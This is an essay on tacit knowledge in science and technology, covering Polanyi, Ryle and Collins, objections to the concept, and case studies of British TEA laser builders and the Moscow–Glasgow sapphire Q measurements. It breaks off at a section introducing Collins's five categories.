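# Tacit knowledge in building scientific apparatus and weapons

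## What tacit knowledge is and how it is detected

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulae or diagrams. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and a competent stranger can store and use. Baking takes both. A recipe gives the weights and the oven temperature, but most bakers learn from another baker how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have argued over the distinction since the middle of the twentieth century. Historians of technology use it to explain why a laboratory or a country may have a full written description of a device and still fail to build one.

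If replication (making a device work, or obtaining a result, a second time in another place or by other people) needs contact with somebody who has done it before, a stolen blueprint is less useful than the thief supposes, and a workshop whose last skilled workers retire loses knowledge that its archive cannot restore. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe tacit knowledge as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". Their fuller definition, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If knowledge can be written down but hasn't been, it is easy to recover while its owner is alive and willing to talk. People who disagree about the concept mostly disagree about how much knowledge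 cannot be written down, and so is harder to recover.

### Polanyi, Ryle and the bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, brought the idea into the study of science with his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *The tacit dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi had a political reason to care about tacit knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article on weapons of mass destruction in a CIA journal, recounts that Polanyi feared for the freedom of science under Hitler and Stalin. He saw a milder version of the danger in Britain, where followers of J. D. Bernal, author of *The Social Function of Science* (1939), wanted the state to plan research. Polanyi and others founded the Society for the Freedom of Science in 1940. If research depends on knowledge too personal for any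 ministry to possess, then only people who have done research can manage it, and the state should not plan it. This motive doesn't refute the idea, but it helps explain why Polanyi wrote so much about the individual scientist and knowledge that is hard to put into words, and so little about the ordinary reasons people leave things unsaid.

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes a cyclist who attends to riding and relies on many small muscular acts to do it. Polanyi called the attending "focal" knowing and the relying "subsidiary" knowing, and held that nobody can know the same thing in both ways at once. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, and anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to their lips and tongue finds that it loses its meaning. People cannot put into words what they know only by relying on it.

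Polanyi answered two objections to the idea that skills involve knowledge people cannot put into words. The first is that motion studies can identify the muscular acts in a skill. He replied that people had the skill before the study, and that a pupil who learns the separate acts must still find the knack of combining them. The second is that instructors teach cycling in words. He replied that the pupil must still work out how to get from the instruction to the act, and that a pupil who does so has discovered something the teacher did not manage to say.

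The bicycle shows how wide that gap can be, because the principle of balancing is no mystery. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. Polanyi himself gave the rule for how sharply. In a steady turn the pull of gravity on the leaning bicycle has to balance the outward effect of the curve, which happens when

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where r is the radius of the curve, v the speed, θ the angle of lean and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees the radius comes to about 29 metres; at half the speed it is about 7. The formula is explicit and correct. A beginner who has memorised it will fall off all the same, since nobody can read off an angle, do the sum and turn the handlebars by the right amount in the time available.

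The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already drawn a related distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) dates his case to 1945–46 and 1949. For Ryle, knowing how is an ability, a bundle of dispositions to act well as circumstances change, while knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. He argued that if acting intelligently always meant consulting a proposition first, then the consulting, which a person can also do well or badly, would need a consultation of its own. The regress would never end, and nobody could begin to act intelligently.

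Ryle's distinction and Polanyi's do not exactly coincide. Many people know how to reset a router and can explain how to do it. Conversely, a man may know that the face across the street is his brother's without knowing which features he recognised. Polanyi gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated when shown photographs of his suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Polanyi's distinction is the relevant one for copying devices, because the question there is what a document can convey.

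### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he had never heard of Polanyi when he wrote up his study of how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. A referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge. In 2001 he listed five kinds of tacit knowledge, but in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he settled on three, which differ in why the knowledge stays unspoken.

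Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could tell but does not. Collins calls it "tacit for no deep reason". The owner may keep it secret, find that writing it out takes too much effort, or not realize that the other person needs to hear it. Collins calls this last case "mismatched saliences". Suppose an Englishwoman lends her bicycle to a German visitor and doesn't think to mention that the right-hand lever works the front brake, which the left lever works on most German bicycles. If the visitor pulls the right lever hard, expecting the rear brake, and is thrown over the handlebars, one sentence from her would have prevented the accident.

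Balancing on a bicycle, by contrast, takes somatic tacit knowledge, which people hold in the trained body and brain. The rider cannot state this knowledge and would gain little from hearing it stated, because human reflexes are too slow to follow the rule. On the Moon a bicycle would topple more slowly, and a rider might just have time to follow it. Collins uses this example to argue that such limits come from the kind of bodies people happen to have.

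According to *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a blog post on Collins's book, cycling in traffic requires not only balance but also an understanding of unspoken conventions that vary by place and period. A newcomer can learn the right of way from a highway code, but not whether a van edging out of a side street in a particular city will stop. Knowing that takes collective tacit knowledge, which a community holds and which people acquire only by living or working in it. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society itself and likens the links between its members' brains to the links between neurones in one brain.

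Collins argues that relational and somatic knowledge can both be made explicit in principle, the relational at least a bit at a time, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". He bases this on the observation that no step-by-step extension of present science would make collective knowledge explicit. He has no proof that it is impossible, and he allows that some genius might explain the social tomorrow. He compares it to gravity in Newton's day, which had plain consequences but no known mechanism.

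In practice one person usually needs all three kinds. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Engineers can mechanise much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still count as a good loaf takes collective knowledge. A learner cannot tell the kinds apart. Until somebody tells the visitor about the brakes, that knowledge looks just like the deeper kinds, and the visitor has to get it in the same way, by spending time with someone who knows.

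### Objections to the concept

Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a form of knowing that, rejecting the division between the two. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* sets out their analysis using the example of a rider named Hannah. She knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some contextually relevant way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of that proposition "under a practical mode of presentation".

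Without the last clause, a person who had only watched cyclists, and who thought correctly "that is a way for me to ride", would already know how to ride. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that someone can know that a certain way is a way to swim and still not know how to swim, and that practical modes of presentation do not adequately explain the difference. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, holds that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Collins stays out of the whole debate. He thinks philosophers began from a definition of knowledge rooted in the explicit and should begin again from doing: "If I can ride a bike I know how to ride a bike".

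That is more a refusal than an argument, but it is enough for the question of copying devices. Even if Hannah's skill consists in knowing a true proposition, her pupil still cannot learn the practical way of thinking of it from a page, so describing the skill this way does not remove the obstacle.

Stephen Turner (1994) raised a deeper objection, at least to collective knowledge. He argued that there is no plausible mechanism by which a "practice", meaning a tacit understanding shared by a group, passes from one person to another. A learner sees only what other people do and how they respond, and builds habits from that and from a personal history of mistakes and corrections. Two cyclists may get through the same junction in the same way every morning, though one watches drivers' faces and the other watches front wheels. *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory* quotes Turner's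 conclusion that no causally sensible account of how people learn gives grounds for thinking that one person's practice has been copied into another.

Gulick (1998), in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, replies that Turner has replaced a thin notion of practice with a "needlessly atomistic" one, in which individual habits must explain everything. Gulick argues that Polanyi's own work can rescue a social account. Other defenders say that people share the norms of an activity, or the objects they handle together, without claiming that they also share the same mental contents.

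Turner seems to be right about the mechanism. Collins more or less concedes this when he says that he uses the social to explain other things and does not try to explain it. But a laboratory that wants to copy an instrument needs a second person who performs as well as the first, whether or not their inner workings match. Turner's view does have one practical consequence. If every pupil rebuilds the skill through trial and correction, a teacher speeds up the process but may not be essential, and a group without one could also acquire the skill, though later and at greater expense.

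Some economists complain that people use the word "tacit" far too freely. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offer a "skeptical economist's guide" in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, and Kimble describes their scheme in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. It separates knowledge that people have already articulated, knowledge they could articulate but have not, and knowledge they cannot articulate at all. Cowan and colleagues set aside the last kind as "not very interesting" and focus on the second. Whether people codify that knowledge (turn it into text, formulae, code or procedures that others can use) depends on the perceived costs and benefits. The costs can be heavy, because somebody has to develop concepts and a vocabulary, write the "codebook", settle disputes over it and keep it up to date.

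Cowan and colleagues also point out that members of a group may know their codebook so well that nobody opens it any more, so a visitor who sees no book wrongly reports tacit knowledge. They charge that many studies of tacit knowledge made this mistake through what they call "an overly casual observational test".

Kimble reports a reply by Paul Duguid that resembles Ryle's regress. A codebook has to be interpreted. If a second codebook supplies the interpretation, it needs a third, and if the first is supposed to explain itself, the argument is circular, so at some point a person has to understand without a codebook. Kimble adds that, in practice, a firm that writes down the part of a job it can see may discard the rest. In its early attempts at knowledge management, Xerox recorded how it thought its work should be done and ignored what people actually did, which later proved vital.

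The regress shows that text can never convey everything a skill requires, but not that the unwritten part is large or hard to acquire in any particular case. The economists are right about this, and Collins's relational category already concedes much of their claim. Steinmueller, in *Economics of knowledge codification*, points out that innovation can improve the technologies of codification, so what is tacit in one decade may not be in the next. Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Today laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Sociologists use the term black-boxing for building a skill into a standard instrument, kit or program so that users no longer need it.

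### How to detect it

Nobody can observe tacit knowledge directly, so researchers have relied on two kinds of evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi use both in their work on nuclear weapons, drawing on designers' recollections and the record of how the weapons spread.

One way to detect tacit knowledge is to watch experts make judgments and ask them for their rules. A doctor examining a patient and a taxonomist identifying a new insect both use skills they learned under a teacher, and Polanyi observes that neither could have learned them from books. He also cites a laboratory experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. This test is cleaner than interviewing a professional because the experimenters know the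 rule and can check both the subjects' performance and their account of it.

When researchers study real experts, they have no known set of rules to check the experts' accounts against. A designer's inability to state a rule today does not prove that no rule exists, and a profession has its own reasons to insist that its judgement is irreplaceable. Experts' claims to tacit knowledge are stronger evidence when someone has checked their judgements against results, and stronger still when others have seriously tried to write down the rules and failed. Such failures are so common among programmers that the economist David Autor named the problem Polanyi's paradox.

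The other approach is to trace copies of a device. The researcher lists everyone who tried to build it and finds out which of them succeeded, what documents each had and whom each had met. Collins's laser study is the model. Dennis tells a similar story about the cyclotron, the early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence developed at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, but Dennis writes that only people who had already built a cyclotron were able to build one elsewhere. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. The hire is weaker evidence than the general pattern because it shows what Tuve, an outstanding experimenter, thought he needed. Nobody knows how well he would have done with the papers alone.

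Tracing copies also assumes that everyone can tell a working copy from a failure. They can with a bomb or an engine, but they may not be able to with a new and delicate measurement, because the only sign that the apparatus works may be that it gives the right result, and the right result is what is in dispute. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, conclude that in novel research scientists can choose between conflicting results only by judging one another's competence, which itself takes collective tacit knowledge. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a tension between Collins's view of tacit knowledge as a real thing that some people have and others lack, and the regress, which makes success a matter of what a community agrees to accept.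 Pinch also questions what some of the empirical examples can support. The most trustworthy cases are therefore those in which the device clearly works or clearly fails.

Even when attempts consistently succeed only after personal contact, this pattern does not show which kind of tacit knowledge was missing. The remedy is better evidence. If one remark was enough, the missing knowledge was relational. If success took weeks of practice at the bench, the knowledge was probably somatic. If it took a long stay with the other group, during which the newcomer learned which results to believe, the knowledge was probably collective.

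### Other reasons why a copy fails

Before any of that, it has to be shown that the failure came from a lack of knowledge. Dennis begins with what a country needs for a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and somewhere to test. A lack of any of these can look to outsiders like missing know-how. There are five rival explanations for a failure that need to be ruled out.

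- Concealment. The makers left something out on purpose. Collins files secrets under relational tacit knowledge, but they need separate treatment, because publication cures them. If outsiders succeed as soon as the full text is in their hands, with no visit and no period of practice, then secrecy was the obstacle.
- Missing materials or equipment. The copyists know what to do and lack the ore, the reagent or the machine tool. A skilled veteran of the original project would fail in their workshop too.
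- Missing money or industry. A device may rest on suppliers and plants that no longer exist or never existed in the country concerned. Here the parts can all be possible to make and still be out of reach, because nobody will pay to make them again.
- Bad management. Dennis credits much of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, to General Leslie Groves, who had built the Pentagon and could assemble people and materials across a continent. A programme with good scientists and nobody like Groves may stall for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. A change of leadership that rescues it with the same staff is the telling sign.
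- Knowledge that nobody had. The first bomb builders, as Dennis points out, had no tacit knowledge of bombs to draw on; they acquired it on the job, from a base in experimental physics and chemistry. A group that attempts a new design is in the same position, and its failures are those of research. The original makers may also have owed their success to something that they never noticed, such as an impurity in a raw material. In that case they could not have passed it on even by working side by side with the copyists.

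These causes often act together, and a lack of tacit knowledge seldom makes it impossible to build the device. Dennis judges that it would probably not stop a secret weapons programme, but would cause more early failures, make trial and error more expensive, and delay completion. Poverty and poor management have the same effects, so a delay alone is weak evidence of missing tacit knowledge until someone has checked what supplies and money the copyists had.

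## The TEA laser: a device nobody built from papers alone

Harry Collins's study of laser builders is an especially useful case of failed copying because lack of money explains very little of the failure. The transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, was bench equipment. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, put its cost at £500 to £2,000, most of it for mirrors, oscilloscopes and detectors that a laser laboratory would have anyway. A physicist who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days, but physicists who had only the published papers could not get one to work.

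### How the laser works

A gas laser is a tube of gas between two mirrors. An electric discharge pumps the gas, meaning that it gives the molecules energy, and light bouncing between the mirrors makes them release that energy as more light of the same wavelength and direction. Carbon dioxide, usually mixed with nitrogen and helium, gives an infrared beam. Raising the pressure puts more molecules in the tube to pump, so in the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power this way.

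The electrical discharge made it hard to run the laser at atmospheric pressure. At a few torr (atmospheric pressure is about 760), a current can spread through the whole gas as an even glow. At higher pressures it usually collapses into an arc, a thin, bright channel that carries nearly all the current and leaves the rest of the gas unpumped. The voltage needed to start a discharge also rises with the pressure and with the distance between the electrodes, so it would be enormous for a long tube of gas at atmospheric pressure with an electrode at each end.

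In a TEA laser the electrodes run along the sides of the tube, so the discharge crosses the gas at right angles to the beam (hence "transversely"). The short gap between the electrodes keeps the voltage manageable, and the current comes in pulses too brief for an arc to build up. Builders called the first design the pin-bar laser, after the shape of its electrodes. In the later "double discharge" design, a small preliminary discharge ionises the gas and triggers the main pulse.

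A Canadian defence research laboratory in Quebec, which Collins calls "Origin", had the first TEA laser running early in 1968, although people had told its builders, in writing and in person, that the principle could not work. A better version followed that autumn, and both stayed classified for two years. Late in 1969 Origin submitted an article, but the journal rejected it because the referee found it not particularly interesting. Origin then held a news conference. At that time nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere. Most British physicists heard the news from a note in New Scientist of 22 January 1970 about a "Plywood Laser", so called because one version had a plywood box for its cavity. The first formal journal article appeared in Applied Physics Letters on 15 June.

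### Seven British laboratories

Collins took up the subject in 1970 as a master's student in sociology at Essex. In the summer of 1971 he set out to find every British laboratory that had built a TEA laser or was trying to. He used snowball sampling, asking at each laboratory for the names of others, and found seven, two in government and five in university departments. To catch any that worked in isolation, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications to the Science Research Council, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks turned up three, four and one laboratory respectively, all of which he already knew about. He interviewed people at the seven, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

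A snowball sample follows personal acquaintance, so it is most likely to miss a laboratory that worked alone from the journals, and a success at such a laboratory would refute the finding. If each of Collins's three checks was as likely to find an isolated laboratory as it was to find the seven, and the checks were independent, all three would have missed such a laboratory about one time in five. A hidden success is unlikely, but the checks don't rule it out.

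He could at least tell success from failure, which is not always possible with new apparatus, because there was little room for argument over whether a laser had fired. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) he recalled that the beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. A working laser could still be inconvenient to use. Maggs recalls in *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* that around 1974 the power varied from pulse to pulse, the discharge gave off an enormous amount of radio noise, and many systems managed only one or two pulses a second. One of Collins's respondents said that laboratories didn't normally demonstrate their big lasers, because these worked perhaps one day in five.

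Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded, except Origin, had learned from another laboratory, through visits and telephone calls or someone moving between them. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, four of which involved a long stay. Only one began simply with a letter. The rest grew out of earlier exchanges or some kind of acquaintance. In one North American case, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man to someone at the source laboratory.

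Collins did not claim that text could never be enough, and he allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything. A British defence laboratory that he calls "Grimbledon" and a laboratory in France came close. They were no more than six months behind Origin with a double discharge laser, although the simpler pin-bar idea seems not to have occurred to them. Collins's concession is a large one, because if two groups could nearly keep up with the inventors through their own research, contact with a working laboratory was a short cut for everybody else rather than the only way to get a laser.

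### Short leads and banister rail

The best-known detail that the papers failed to carry is the length of a wire. In a TEA laser a large capacitor stores the charge for each pulse and releases it through a lead to the top electrode. Any wire opposes a change in the current through it. This property is called inductance, and it grows with the length of the wire. In an idealised circuit without resistance, the current from the capacitor reaches its peak after a time

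t = (π/2) √(LC)

where L is the inductance and C the capacitance. Four times the inductance doubles the time that the current takes to build up, and a slow pulse gives an arc the chance to form.

A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not where to place them or how long the leads between them should be. In Collins's account in Physics Today, a builder with only a diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A builder who had visited a working laboratory instead made a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as the people there had done.

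Verbal instructions helped less than one might expect. Collins worked with the physicist Bob Harrison while Harrison built his first TEA laser, and the two published on the subject together in 1975. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins recalls that Harrison knew from the start that the top leads had to be "short". He made them what he considered short, and the laser did not work. Eventually he found that to make them short by other TEA laser builders' standards, he had to mount the capacitors upside down in a strong steel frame, with their terminals almost at the electrode. Physicists later worked out the role of inductance and specified a length of 8 inches (20 centimetres) or less.

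That figure is explicit, and a stranger with a ruler can use it. So the length of the leads could always have been put into words, but for a few years nobody knew how to describe it more precisely than "short".

The electrodes caused a different kind of trouble, because the written instructions for them were exact. One double discharge design called for electrodes with a "Rogowski profile", a curve that keeps the electric field even across the gap, with no sharp edge where an arc could start. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Yet the lasers worked perfectly well at another British laboratory, which had cut rough shapes with templates and a file, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

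Collins estimated that the laboratory which struggled with the machining lost perhaps six months and £2,000, and that collaboration would have saved both. The source laboratory held a mistaken belief about tolerances that one sentence from the people with the file would have corrected, so it isn't obvious that anyone lacked a skill. But the British universities were barely talking to one another. Leaving Grimbledon aside, in eight of the fifteen possible pairs the two laboratories had not heard of each other in connection with the laser. When Collins deliberately passed news of useful progress from one laboratory to another, the second made no attempt to contact the first.

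### What the builders themselves did not know

The successful laboratories did not list everything that mattered, mostly because they did not know what mattered. A spokesman at Origin told Collins that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought quite insignificant. He had noticed this only because of his previous experience.

The double discharge laser came from a mistaken guess. Its developers had replaced the pins with rows of fins, and the results were poor. They suspected that the electric field was too uniform, so they put trigger wires near the fins to disturb it. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they expected. One of them told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how such lasers work. Some versions seem to have worked because the trigger pulse ionised the gas with electrons, and others because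 it used ultraviolet light. A builder in this position can only show a visitor the whole apparatus and hope that the visitor copies the right parts. One British group copied a working laser exactly, as far as they could see, but theirs failed. They could not explain why and gave up.

The philosopher Thornton asks in what sense the builders had knowledge about the length of the leads if nobody knew that it mattered. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton argues that the builders who got short leads by copying an existing design were not sensitive to the length at all, and that the short lead was a by-product of the copying. This seems right, at least for the copyists, who knew that they should build their laser like the one they had seen but not that the length of its leads mattered.

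Thornton's point implies, though he doesn't say so, that a scale drawing or a good photograph of the steel frame would have conveyed the short lead as well as a visit, even if nobody understood why it mattered. The circuit diagram failed because it was the wrong kind of document. Collins mentions that there was probably an unwritten etiquette that laboratory visitors could remember what they saw but could not take photographs.

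In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins returned to the laser and stated the results more starkly. Nobody had succeeded by learning from a middleman who had not built one. Even when the informant had built a laser and seemed to talk freely, a learner was unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and some never succeeded. Collins also called the passage of knowledge invisible, because scientists could not tell whether they could build the laser until they tried.

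The evidence about middlemen is thin. The 1974 paper has only two reports of failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but no laser. Collins took these failures to mean that knowledge cannot be separated from the skilled person who carries it. But they could also have happened because the learner had no working laser to look at, or because the middleman could pass on only what the original builders had chosen to tell.

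According to Thornton, Collins also observed that a scientist who already had a working TEA laser had surprising difficulty building a second one like it, even with explicit instructions. This is harder to explain in terms of knowledge passing between people, since he was already a successful builder himself. Thornton doesn't say what went wrong. If the scientist had got some feature of the first laser right by luck, then nobody had the knowledge he needed to build the second.

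### How much was secrecy

Collins's interviews give plenty of evidence that scientists held things back. A member of Origin said that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors have done the thing, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Another scientist complained of "pseudo publications", which looked like full articles but left something out on purpose. In person, scientists usually answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One man said he always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

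Collins found no sign of military or commercial secrecy about the laser's design in Britain. He blamed laboratories' reluctance to share information on competition, above all the fear in small university laboratories that a larger one would take their ideas and get ahead. Grimbledon was already far ahead and had little to fear, and most of the others went there for help.

Collins has given two accounts of how much the literature left out. In the 2021 interview he said that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser. In 1974 he wrote that the early articles, at least, were claims to priority and little else, and that some builders thought they would have done more harm than good. The older account deserves more weight because it rests on interviews that were then fresh. But it also weakens the finding that nobody built the laser from papers alone. If the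 early papers were not meant to be sufficient, it is no surprise that people who relied on them failed, and their failure is poor evidence about whether a full and honest description would be enough.

Secrecy can't explain everything, though. Laboratories failed even after closely examining a working laser "in a non-secretive atmosphere", and went back for more visits and calls. The equations for the electrodes came with a misleading impression that nobody meant to give. Origin's people could hardly have hidden the importance of inductance while they still thought it unimportant.

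Collins later classed the length of Harrison's leads, like the scientists' secrets, as relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could tell others, and said that his early studies paid too little attention to the differences between kinds of tacit knowledge. His laser examples show that personal contact can be the only practical way to get a piece of knowledge, but they give little support to the stronger idea that some knowledge could never be written down. Some of what the builders knew may have been harder to put into words. One of the developers told Collins that the crucial part was getting the mechanical arrangements "all integrated together", and compared it to the black art of building radar transmitters. But neither of them broke that remark down into anything testable.

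Seven British laboratories and one device are also a small base for conclusions about science in general. Collins himself called the field "probably untypically suitable" for his thesis in 1974, because it was so new that physicists had not picked up the relevant skills in their training, and because the skill took the form of visible objects. *Replication after Collins* (2025), an ethnography of replication in psychology, finds that researchers who repeat a study have to work out what counts as the same experiment, and how far the result depends on skill, judgement and feeling. This is some support from a very different field, although psychologists have no sign of success as clear as a laser making a wall smoke.

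The best test of the secrecy explanation would be an article written to leave nothing out. One had appeared in the Review of Scientific Instruments by the time Collins published. It included cross-sectional scale drawings, mechanical and electrical layouts, coordinates for the curves, photographs, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build a double discharge laser from it.

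Collins left the outcome open, remarking only that it "should be interesting", so the 1974 study contains no result from its most informative trial. In 1985 he stated that nobody had succeeded from written sources, but this doesn't reveal the trial's outcome, because by then the laboratory no longer counted as working from text alone. It had begun by telephoning the authors to ask whether the printed tolerances were really correct. After the call, its physicists decided to have an outside contractor make the electrodes, using graphite instead of aluminium.

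## Measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings: Moscow and Glasgow

The first articles on the TEA laser left out so much that their readers' failures are weak evidence about what readers could do with a full written account. Collins later studied a measurement with a better written record, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported for about twenty years that its sapphire crystals kept vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. Braginsky and two colleagues described their methods in a book published in English in 1985. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but none of them got a result close to Moscow's before the summer of 1999.

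### The quality factor

A struck bell loses a little of its energy in every cycle of vibration until it falls silent. The quality factor, or Q, expresses how slowly this happens. It is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration, divided by the energy lost in one cycle. Experimenters work it out from the time that the ringing takes to fade:

Q = π f τ

where f is the frequency and τ is the time in which the amplitude falls to 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its starting value. For example, Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, set a crystal vibrating 127,000 times a second and found that τ was about 192 seconds, which gives a Q of 7.7 × 10⁷.

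The Moscow group claimed Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature, with crystals that vibrated about 40,000 times a second. The formula gives a τ of 53 minutes for such a crystal. The best Western value, about 5 × 10⁷, corresponds to less than seven minutes. In explaining Q, Collins wrongly treats it as roughly a number of seconds, which would mean a crystal could ring for years, but this mistake doesn't affect the rest of his account.

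Builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted a high Q to reduce the effect of thermal vibration in the mirrors. The detectors bounce laser light off mirrors at the ends of long arms to measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths. *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors of Test Mass Materials* (Sneddon, 2001), a Glasgow doctoral thesis, puts the expected change at one part in 10²¹ or 10²². Over a 4-kilometre arm that is at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which the mirrors' thermal vibration can hide. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues, 2015) explains that the mechanical losses in a mirror determine this thermal noise. In a high-Q material, thermal motion is concentrated near the mirror's natural frequencies, which are well above most of the frequencies at which the detectors operate, so less of it remains at the signal's frequencies.

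Detectors then under construction had mirrors of fused silica, a very pure glass. Sneddon writes that physicists had long known that sapphire's Q was almost ten times that of the best fused silica, but that nobody outside Russia had managed to measure it.

### The exchange of visits

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards one of the Moscow physicists, whom Collins calls "Checkhov", spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with 20 suspensions. Their best Q was about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to ask what they were doing wrong, Checkhov looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had told them.

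Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. In mid-June, after a further week of work, the group measured a Q above 10⁸, and then did so again with American-grown sapphire. Collins (2000), in a working paper also called *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, adds that by 10 September a member of the Glasgow group had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Sneddon's thesis reports 2.59 × 10⁸ for one sample, the highest anyone had measured outside Russia.

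The American crystal performed as well as the Russian ones, so the difference between Moscow's results and those in the West had to come mainly from how people made the measurement. Western physicists had wondered whether the Russians had better sapphire, perhaps grown for military use, since the early Moscow work was connected with gyroscopes for cruise missiles. The Moscow group had done nothing to correct this impression.

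It is harder to say how much the last week of contact added. The poor crystal explains at least part of Glasgow's failure over the winter, and nobody knows what the group would have measured in January 1999 if Checkhov had left a good one.

### Where the energy goes

The experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder, 5 to 10 centimetres long, in a single loop of thread or wire around its middle, with both ends of the loop clamped above it. They pump the air out of the chamber and set the crystal vibrating with an alternating electric field. Then they switch off the field and track how the vibration dies away, using a laser beam reflected from a dot of aluminium on one end of the crystal.

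Anything that takes energy from the crystal shortens the ringing. The losses add up:

1/Q (measured) = 1/Q (crystal) + 1/Q (suspension) + 1/Q (remaining gas) + …

A crystal with a true Q of 4 × 10⁸ will therefore measure only 5 × 10⁷ if seven eighths of the energy loss happens outside it. An experimenter can easily get a reading that is too low, but almost nothing will accidentally keep a crystal vibrating at its own frequency. The higher of two readings taken in good faith was therefore normally the better one, which gave the physicists a fairly clear sign of success, as the builders of the TEA laser had.

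Much of the skill was in suspending the crystal. If the thread has a natural frequency close to the crystal's, it draws energy from the crystal. The Glasgow group had used threads about as long as those planned for a full-sized detector, whereas Checkhov made his as short as he could. A short thread's natural frequencies are further apart, so one of them is less likely to match the crystal's. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply at the point where the thread entered, to stop it rubbing, but not so sharply that it cut the thread.

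Glasgow had been using steel piano wire. Checkhov brought a very fine Chinese silk, which the Moscow group had chosen after other silks gave lower Q values. Fine tungsten wire could roughly double the Q, but it needed exactly the right polish and was much more sensitive to a poor clamp, so he used silk for most runs and saved tungsten for the last measurement.

Checkhov treated the vacuum the same way. The Glasgow group pumped for about two and a half hours before every run. He pumped for half as long and accepted a pressure ten or a hundred times higher, because he could still learn most of what he needed.

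The thread also needed grease where it touched the crystal. With too little it stuck and slipped, and with too much the crystal wobbled. Checkhov showed the group two ways to apply it. In one, he rubbed lard into a thick Italian thread, wiped most of it off and hung the crystal from this thread, which left a faint greasy ring. He then rehung the crystal from the silk thread, laying the silk in the ring. The other way was to draw the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group chose to grease the thread behind the ear, and found that some people's skin greased it reliably while other people's was too dry. Their notebooks recorded whose grease was on which thread.

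The leader of the Glasgow team, "Donald" in Collins's account, thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to try several arrangements in a morning, get the same Q each time and be tempted to conclude that this was the crystal's Q. Checkhov would spend days changing one thing after another by tiny amounts before he believed such a figure.

### Five categories of unspoken knowledge

Collins used the case to try out the list of five kinds of tacit knowledge that he later reduced to three.

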